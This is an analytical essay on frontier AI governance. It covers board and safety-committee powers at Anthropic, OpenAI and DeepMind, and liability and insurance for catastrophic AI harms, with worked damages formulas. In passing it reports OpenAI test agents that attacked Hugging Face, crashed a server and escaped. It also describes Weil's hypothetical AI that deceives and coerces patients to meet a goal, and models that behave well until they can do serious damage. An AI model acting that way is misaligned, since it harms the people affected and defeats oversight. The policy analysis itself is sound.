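
Elon Musk, who helped found and fund OpenAI, sued it for allegedly abandoning its charitable purpose. In May 2026 the jury found that he had sued too late. It did not reach the merits, so the verdict does not settle whether OpenAI's restructuring was proper.

The trial produced the best evidence so far that an internal safety body can delay a release. Kolter testified that his committee had formally requested a delay twice, that its requests for more data had held up other models, and that nobody had pushed back. He was under oath, but his testimony also helped OpenAI, which was defending itself against the charge that its non-profit had lost control. The public does not know which models the committee delayed or for how long, and might not know about the delays at all without an unrelated lawsuit.

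The attack on Hugging Face raises more doubt about how well the committee works. Not For Private Gain reports that on 27 June OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and the company resumed the tests three days later. OpenAI has said the committee will oversee its investigation, but it has not said whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier warnings. The committee's authority covers the development of models as well as their release, so it could have acted if it had known.

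California's attorney general can hold OpenAI to the 2025 conditions, and he is also suing the company for nuisance over its escaped agents. The lawsuit could produce records showing whether the safety committee received the warnings, which would help him judge whether OpenAI has kept to those conditions. One expert told Fortune that if OpenAI's structure made a public offering difficult, he would not be surprised if the company asked the states to change the conditions.

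### One disputed release, followed through both companies

Suppose that management at each company wants to release a new model next week, and the safety staff think it is too dangerous.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides first | Management | The chief executive or someone he designates, after advice from an internal safety group |
| Who can stop the release | A majority of the board | The foundation's safety committee, or a majority of the company's board |
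| Who can replace those people | The trust for four directors, the founders in effect for three | The foundation's board |
| Who outside can enforce the duties | Shareholders with $2 million of shares | The two attorneys general, for their conditions; shareholders with 2%, for the duty to balance |

At Anthropic, the staff's best hope would be the board's safety and risk committee. In October its members were Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, and the trust had chosen both. Nothing guarantees that the dispute would reach them before the release. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement in the prospectus for management to defer to the board on such a decision. The trustees could not step in themselves, because the registration statement denies them authority over daily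 management and strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026).

If the dispute did reach the full board, the four directors the trust elects could outvote the other three. But loops reports that one of the four seats had been empty since May. With the other seats filled, the vote could be tied at three against three. Under the charter in force before the offering, the chief executive could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest, so the vacancy could have decided the outcome in management's favour.

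The board could also dismiss Amodei as chief executive, but it could not remove him as a director because the founders' votes control that seat. If the trust replaced its directors with stricter ones, the founders might try to win over the employees and overrule the trust. Amodei announced the training delay of November 2026 himself, so it shows that management was willing to delay training but not whether the trust could have forced it to.

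OpenAI's route is shorter because its safety committee can halt a release without first winning a vote of the commercial board, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. If Altman ignored the committee, the company's directors could dismiss him, and if they refused, the foundation could replace them. But most of the directors also sit on the foundation's board, so they would in effect be deciding whether to remove themselves.

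On paper, OpenAI is better equipped to stop a single release, because one small committee has explicit power to do so. Anthropic has the more independent body for choosing directors, since its trustees neither own shares nor sit on the company's board. Neither structure would help much if its part-time overseers never heard about a dispute.

### A lab inside a larger company

Google DeepMind is part of Google, whose management can overrule or replace the lab's leaders. No trust or foundation sits above the lab. Google belongs to Alphabet, an ordinary corporation whose founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold just over half of the votes. Incorporating the lab as a separate subsidiary would not change much, because under Delaware law the directors of a wholly owned company manage it for the benefit of its parent.

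When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the lab's founders negotiated an ethics board, but Google never named its members. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended years of talks about giving the lab a more independent legal structure. Internal councils now review DeepMind's models, but they answer to the management that decides on releases.

Alphabet, however, can delay a model more easily than Anthropic or OpenAI can. It takes in more than $100 billion a quarter, mostly from advertising, so a delay would put a much smaller part of its income at risk. Google held back its chatbot technology in 2021, but hurried out a chatbot in February 2023 after ChatGPT became popular. Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value in a day when an advertisement showed the chatbot making a factual error. The company's competition had changed since 2021, but its owners and its directors'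 duties were the same.

### Whether the overseers would find out

Directors and trustees mostly learn about a model from the managers they are supposed to oversee. SB 53 gives them another source by requiring large developers to share employees' anonymous internal reports with directors at least once a quarter. That may be too slow, because OpenAI allegedly tested GPT-4o for a week, and a warning raised during a test that short could reach the board two months after the release.

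Two inexpensive changes would help. A company could let its safety staff report directly to the board, and it could require management to notify the board before releasing a model over the safety staff's written objection. Anthropic already has a similar rule for other decisions. According to loops, its charter required the company to notify the trust before transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else.

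If the directors still did nothing, employees could threaten to resign together, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023. They were defending their chief executive and a share sale from which they stood to gain, whereas a threat over safety would cost employees money. Employees would also have to make the threat before the model's release, while the people who built it were still hard to replace.

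## Insurance and harms too large for a company to pay

Damages, fines and settlements deter a developer only up to the amount it can pay. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if it could not pay a court's award in full. The usual remedy is insurance, since an insurer adds its own money to the company's and has a reason to monitor the company. But insurers may not have enough money to cover the worst accidents that AI researchers worry about.

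### Why the size of a disaster stops mattering

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of someone with $30,000, who has no more to lose from a $100,000 accident than from a $30,000 one. More generally, a company with assets A that faces a loss L with probability p expects to pay

p × min(A, L)

where min(A, L) is the smaller of the two amounts. Society expects to lose p × L.

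Suppose a new model has a 0.1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, so the expected harm is $1 billion. If the developer can pay at most $131 billion, about what Anthropic had when it filed to sell its shares, it expects to pay at most $131 million. Even if every victim sued and won, the developer would bear only 13% of the expected harm.

The cap also affects which precautions are worth buying for the developer. Halving the chance of the disaster would save society $500 million on average and the developer $65.5 million. Halving the size of the disaster, perhaps with a faster way to shut down a runaway agent, would also save society $500 million on average, but it would save the developer nothing because a $500 billion loss would still take everything it has.

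A high share price adds little to what victims could collect. Investors pay a lot for a developer's shares because they expect years of profits, but a trillion-dollar disaster would drive away customers and probably lead the government to intervene. The company could not then raise money for victims by selling new shares at anything like the old price. A bankruptcy court might give the victims ownership of the company, but it would be worth far less than before.

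The owners do stand to lose the value of their shares. If the disaster wiped out a company worth $2 trillion, their expected loss would be $2 billion, which is more than the expected harm. That gives them a strong reason to avoid the disaster, at least if they are founders with most of their wealth in the company. But they would lose the same amount in a $10 trillion disaster, so their incentive doesn't keep up as the possible harm grows.

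Shavell found that judgment-proof companies (those that can't pay in full for the harm they cause) take more care under negligence than under strict liability. Suppose a $100 million precaution would halve the 0.1% risk. Under strict liability, it cuts the developer's expected liability by $65.5 million, so the developer skips it. Under negligence, if courts regard the precaution as reasonable care, taking it removes the entire $131 million of expected liability, so the developer takes it.

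Companies in this position also have little reason to buy insurance. A fair premium for full cover against the trillion-dollar disaster would be $1 billion, and $869 million of that would pay for harm the developer could otherwise leave uncompensated.

### When insurers act as regulators

An insurer can charge clients more for risky conduct, inspect them, require particular safeguards, make them pay part of each loss, or refuse to insure them. In the bathroom case, the developer's insurer might have asked for the test results on long conversations and refused to cover the model until the testers had their three weeks. The managers would then have had to choose between a delay and an uninsured release.

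Insurance can also make companies less careful because somebody else pays for their accidents, a problem economists call moral hazard. In Shavell's model, compulsory full insurance leads to the right amount of care if insurers can observe how careful a company is and set the premium accordingly. If they can't, the company takes no care. For example, a power company with a fully insured nuclear plant has no financial reason to train its operators better if its insurer can't tell whether it has done so.

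Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, tries to establish when insurers do more good than harm. Something must already be making companies careless, or there is nothing for an insurer to correct. The insurer must then find it worthwhile to prevent accidents, which is likeliest under these conditions:

- The policies are large, and a few big companies hold them.
- The insurer specialises in the risk, ideally as a mutual, which its policyholders own.
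- It has few competitors, because rivals could otherwise copy its safety research and undercut its prices.
- Liability is clear and strict. If it depends on proving carelessness, an insurer can save money by helping its client hide the evidence. Trout cites research which found that cyber insurers hired lawyers who buried damaging information.

Insurers have a mixed record on rare disasters. A 1981 study inferred from nuclear insurers' premiums that they expected serious reactor damage about once in 400 years of a reactor's operation. A government-commissioned report had estimated once in 20,000 years, and later accident data fitted the insurers' figure better. But before September 2001, American insurers typically included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge, and the attacks that month cost them $32.5 billion. Trout concludes that insurers price recognised dangers fairly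 well but are unprepared for those they never considered. This is a serious limitation for insuring AI, because developers are still discovering what their systems can do.

For the most capable AI, Trout sees considerable potential in insuring catastrophic accidents that hurt outsiders, and much less in insuring everyday faults, which customers already punish. Unexpectedly, the paper concludes that the judgment-proof problem is not the main reason for the largest developers to be careless. Trout asked whether each developer could pay $20 billion, roughly the most that one company can insure commercially. Alphabet and Microsoft clearly could. Trout was unsure about Anthropic in 2025, but the company could now pay that sum six times over. The paper gives more weight to other causes of carelessness: the race for customers, safety research that rivals can copy, the damage one developer's accident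 would do to the whole industry's reputation, and overconfident founders.

This conclusion depends on the $20 billion test. No developer could pay the full damages for a $1 trillion loss, and commercial insurance would barely help. Adding $20 billion of insurance to the developer's $131 billion would raise victims' expected compensation from $131 million to $151 million, while the expected harm is $1 billion.

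### What insurers cover in 2026

Most businesses that use AI do not know whether their insurance covers it. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Many older policies, such as those for cyberattacks or professional errors, neither mention nor exclude AI, which insurers call silent cover, so a claim depends on how a court reads the wording.

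Some insurers are ending the uncertainty by excluding AI. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, has published clauses that exclude claims "arising out of" generative AI from general liability policies, and the insurer W. R. Berkley has filed its own exclusion. In the bathroom case, an older policy might well have covered the two hospital stays, but with Verisk's exclusion the retailer would have to pay for them itself. Exclusions therefore make victims more likely to need the developer's money, especially if the business that deployed the AI is small.

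Other insurers sell specialist policies. According to Leung and colleagues, Munich Re has insured against declining model performance since 2018, and Armilla began selling AI liability cover through the Lloyd's of London market in April 2025. Coalition covers the response to deepfakes. The study relies mostly on insurers' public statements about these products, which may describe broader cover than the contracts provide.

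Such policies are hard to price. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, point out that the length of task an AI agent can complete alone doubles about every four months, so past claims are a poor guide to next year's. They suggest basing prices partly on tests of the system, which would give insurers a commercial reason to demand the evaluations that regulators struggle to obtain. They believe cover for AI agents could reach billions of dollars per business by 2030 if insurers share data and standards. Several of them work for insurers that would sell this cover, but the group also includes academics and staff of Anthropic and OpenAI.

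Insurers also need losses to be largely independent, as house fires are. But three developers supply the models behind more than 80% of business deployments, so a single faulty update could injure customers of thousands of insured businesses on the same day. For now, Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude losses that start with a failure at the model's supplier. This would protect insurers from ruin but leave a retailer uninsured against the fault it is least able to prevent.

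Nolan reports that Anthropic warned in its share registration that there may be no single insurer able to cover a catastrophic AI incident, and that the industry "in the aggregate" might lack the capacity too. Trout puts the spare capital behind all American property and casualty insurance at about $1.1 trillion. The disaster in the example would use up nearly all of that money, which also backs the country's home, car and business policies.

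### Who pays when cover runs out

Scholars have proposed several ways to deal with harms on this scale. The table shows who would pay for the trillion-dollar disaster under each, assuming that courts still function.

| Remedy | Who pays first | Who bears the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory insurance | The insurer up to the policy's limit, and the developer | Victims |
| Strict liability for unusually dangerous activity | The developer and any insurer it has | Victims |
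| Extra damages for near misses | The developer, mostly in earlier cases | Victims of the disaster, because the earlier awards went to other people |
| Industry pool | The developer, then its rivals | Victims, once the rivals reach their limits |
| State backing | The developer and its insurers, then the government | Taxpayers, and victims if the government's own limit is too low |

### Compulsory insurance

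Trout proposes requiring insurance only from the few frontier developers, and only for named catastrophes. Each would need a policy of about $2 billion or more that does not exclude biological weapons, failures of critical infrastructure or similar dangers. A developer could not satisfy the rule with a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent, because a captive would have no independent reason to object to a release. Trout expects ordinary insurers to refuse to write such large policies. The government would therefore encourage developers to form a mutual insurer, and threaten to make insurers share the risk in a joint association if the developers did not form one.

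A $2 billion policy would add less than 2% to what victims could collect from a developer with $131 billion, so its main benefit would be supervision by the insurer, which could impose conditions or refuse cover. The price alone would hardly restrain a large developer. Insurers told Trout they might charge 6% to 10% of the limit for smaller catastrophe policies. At that rate, $2 billion of cover would cost $120 million to $200 million a year, or about a day of Anthropic's revenue.

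The strongest argument against the proposal is that nobody inside an insurer can judge these models well enough. Trout answers that a mutual insurer could borrow engineers from the developers, as nuclear insurers have done from plant operators, and that even crude pricing by the scale of a company's operations would discourage excessive risk. But those engineers may be reluctant to fail their own employer's model. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance, though it did not fund the paper.

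Compulsory insurance can also shut out small firms. Shavell (2005) warns in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that financial requirements may exclude companies with few assets from activities that would be worth allowing. A premium of $120 million would put most start-ups out of business. Trout's mandate largely avoids this by applying to only a few frontier developers. A broader version by Gabriel Weil, a law professor, would make the required cover grow with a model's dangerous capabilities. Weil explains in *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk* that a company could then train or release a model only if it persuaded an insurer to write a policy it could afford. A small firm with a harmless model would need little cover, but one with a dangerous model might be unable to buy enough at any price, and the requirement is partly intended to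 have that effect.

### Strict liability for unusually dangerous activity

People who blast rock with dynamite or keep tigers have to pay for the resulting injuries no matter how careful they were. American courts apply this rule to uncommon activities that remain highly dangerous even when everyone takes reasonable care. Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that training and releasing powerful models nobody fully understands should count as such an activity.

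Weil's main reason for favoring strict liability is that courts consider too narrow a question in negligence cases. After a car accident, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the risk. Similarly, a developer that ran all the standard tests would probably escape liability for a disaster, even if a careful company would have waited for better tests. Under strict liability, the developer would have to pay anyway, so it would have to consider whether to release the model at all.

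The rule most affects accidents that a developer can afford. It does not raise the cap on what a developer pays for larger ones, and as in the example of the $100 million precaution, a company that cannot pay full damages may take less care under strict liability than under negligence. Courts may also hesitate to call AI "uncommon" when hundreds of millions of people use it, although very few companies train frontier models. Developers could move to countries with weaker rules, and victims might then struggle to enforce a judgment against them.

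### Damages for near misses

Weil's more original proposal is to make developers pay for the risk of disasters that have not happened. In his example, an AI system running a risky drug trial fails to recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part. Some suffer serious side effects and sue. The system's conduct shows that it will deceive people to reach a goal, and a more capable system with the same tendency might do far worse. The court would therefore award punitive damages for that larger risk, on top of compensation for the side effects.

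*How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, also by Weil, gives the formula for one claimant's punitive award:

S = N × (C_P / C_T) × (E_P / E_A)

N is the expected harm from disasters too large to compensate, as a reasonable developer would have estimated it when training or releasing the system. C_P is the claimant's own loss, and C_T is the total loss the system is expected to cause in cases that courts can handle. E_P measures how far precautions against the claimant's injury would also reduce the risk of disaster. It is 1 if halving the chance of the injury would also halve the risk of disaster, and 0.2 if it would cut that risk by only a tenth. E_A is the average of this measure over all the injuries.

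Take the 0.1% chance of a $1 trillion disaster, so that N is $1 billion. Suppose the system causes $50 million of ordinary harm, and E_A is 0.5. A deceived patient who lost $5 million, with an E_P of 1, would receive

$1 billion × 0.1 × 2 = $200 million

in punitive damages. A customer who lost $5 million because of a bad cleaning recipe might have an E_P of 0.2, and would receive $40 million. The developer would then have most to gain from preventing the faults that could lead to disaster. If it merely hid or suppressed small accidents and left N unchanged, the formula would divide the same $1 billion among the remaining claimants.

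The weakness of this approach is that N, the expected harm from such disasters, is hard to estimate. In the AXRP interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil describes a system with a 1-in-10,000 chance of killing a million people and a 1-in-a-million chance of causing human extinction. At $10 million a life, a figure that American agencies use, the smaller disaster adds $1 billion to N. Extinction adds $80 billion, counting only people alive now. If experts' estimates of the chance of extinction ranged from a tenth of that figure to ten times it, N could be anything from $9 billion to $801 billion. The higher amount would bankrupt a developer with $131 billion, so the judgment-proof problem would return.

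Weil replies that juries can make mistakes as long as their awards are not consistently too high or too low, because developers respond to the award they expect. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), he adds that every policy on AI risk relies on uncertain estimates. Both replies have some merit, but errors average out only over many awards. A developer that faces only one or two of these cases could lose everything because of a jury's mistake, or pay almost nothing.

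The proposal would also require new law. There is no precedent for basing punitive damages on harm that never occurred, and ordinary carelessness does not justify them. The patient's award would be forty times the compensation, far above the Supreme Court's usual limit. Weil thinks legislatures are more likely than courts to make these changes, but Congress or a state would have to write the rule so that it survives a constitutional challenge.

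Finally, near misses have to be common. Weil calculates that with 1,000 near misses for every disaster, punitive damages could deter harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss. At Trout's limit of $20 billion, that is $20 trillion. With ten near misses per disaster, the figure falls to $200 billion, which is too little to deter the disaster in the example. A model that behaved well until it could do serious damage might produce no near misses.

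### Industry pools and the nuclear precedent

American nuclear power shows how insurers, companies and the state can divide a very large risk. In the 1950s, power companies largely refused to build reactors without affordable insurance. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 made insurance compulsory, concentrated liability on plant operators and capped it. Today each plant carries about $500 million of insurance. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country contributes to a second layer of about $13 billion, as Trout and colleagues describe. Operators owe nothing beyond that, and Congress decides what help to give.

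Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a similar pool for AI. If one frontier developer could not pay for a disaster, its rivals would cover the excess in proportion to the risk each posed, which a formula might estimate from their computing power and AI revenue. Each developer would have a reason to object when another cut its tests short, but could not easily do so without information about its rivals' models and protection from antitrust claims.

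The nuclear industry's experience suggests that sharing the cost of accidents is not enough to make companies police one another effectively. Congress added the operators' shared layer of coverage in 1975, but Trout notes that they built an effective body to police one another only after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Careful developers would also object to paying for a reckless one. An AI disaster would probably reduce every developer's revenue at once, so the pool would have less money just when it had to pay victims.

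The two nuclear layers together would cover little more than 1% of a $1 trillion loss. Weil argues that a cap on liability makes sense if the aim is to compensate victims quickly, but that it removes the incentive to prevent the largest accidents. He adds that regulators knew how to make reactors safe, whereas nobody yet knows how to make the most powerful AI safe. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, considers the nuclear system a success because clear liability and compulsory insurance gave insurers a reason to study the danger. Insurers still inspect each site and charge more where they find problems. This is a much stronger argument for copying the inspections than for copying the cap.

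### The state as insurer of last resort

A government may end up paying for a disaster whether or not it has promised to. After the September 2001 attacks, insurers withdrew terrorism coverage, and the US federal government agreed to share future losses. Trout and colleagues estimate that an AI catastrophe with about $100 billion of direct damage could cost the economy several trillion dollars if insurers withdrew again and caused a slowdown.

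The objection to state-backed compensation is moral hazard. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) warns that the public could bear the losses while companies keep the profits. Developers could take larger risks knowing that taxpayers would pay, and investors would have less reason to stop them.

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), another paper by Trout, proposes charging developers for this protection. In the trillion-dollar example, $849 billion of the loss would remain after the developer and its insurers had paid all they could. If the chance of that loss were 0.1%, a fair fee for covering the remainder would be $849 million. The government would spend the fees on research to reduce the risk. A developer that made its model safer would pay less, so the fee would restore much of the incentive lost because a developer can't pay more than its assets. But if the true chance were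 1%, the fair fee would be $8.5 billion, and developers would lobby hard for the lower estimate.

Trout acknowledges that governments, like companies, are judgment-proof (unable to pay the damages they would owe) if a disaster threatens humanity's survival. Nobody could collect compensation after extinction, or after a collapse that left no working courts. Charging developers a fee in advance, or damages for near misses, would still make them account for part of that risk. Both depend on recognising the danger early enough to put a price on it. Weil accepts that if near misses prove rare, governments may have to require approval before release.
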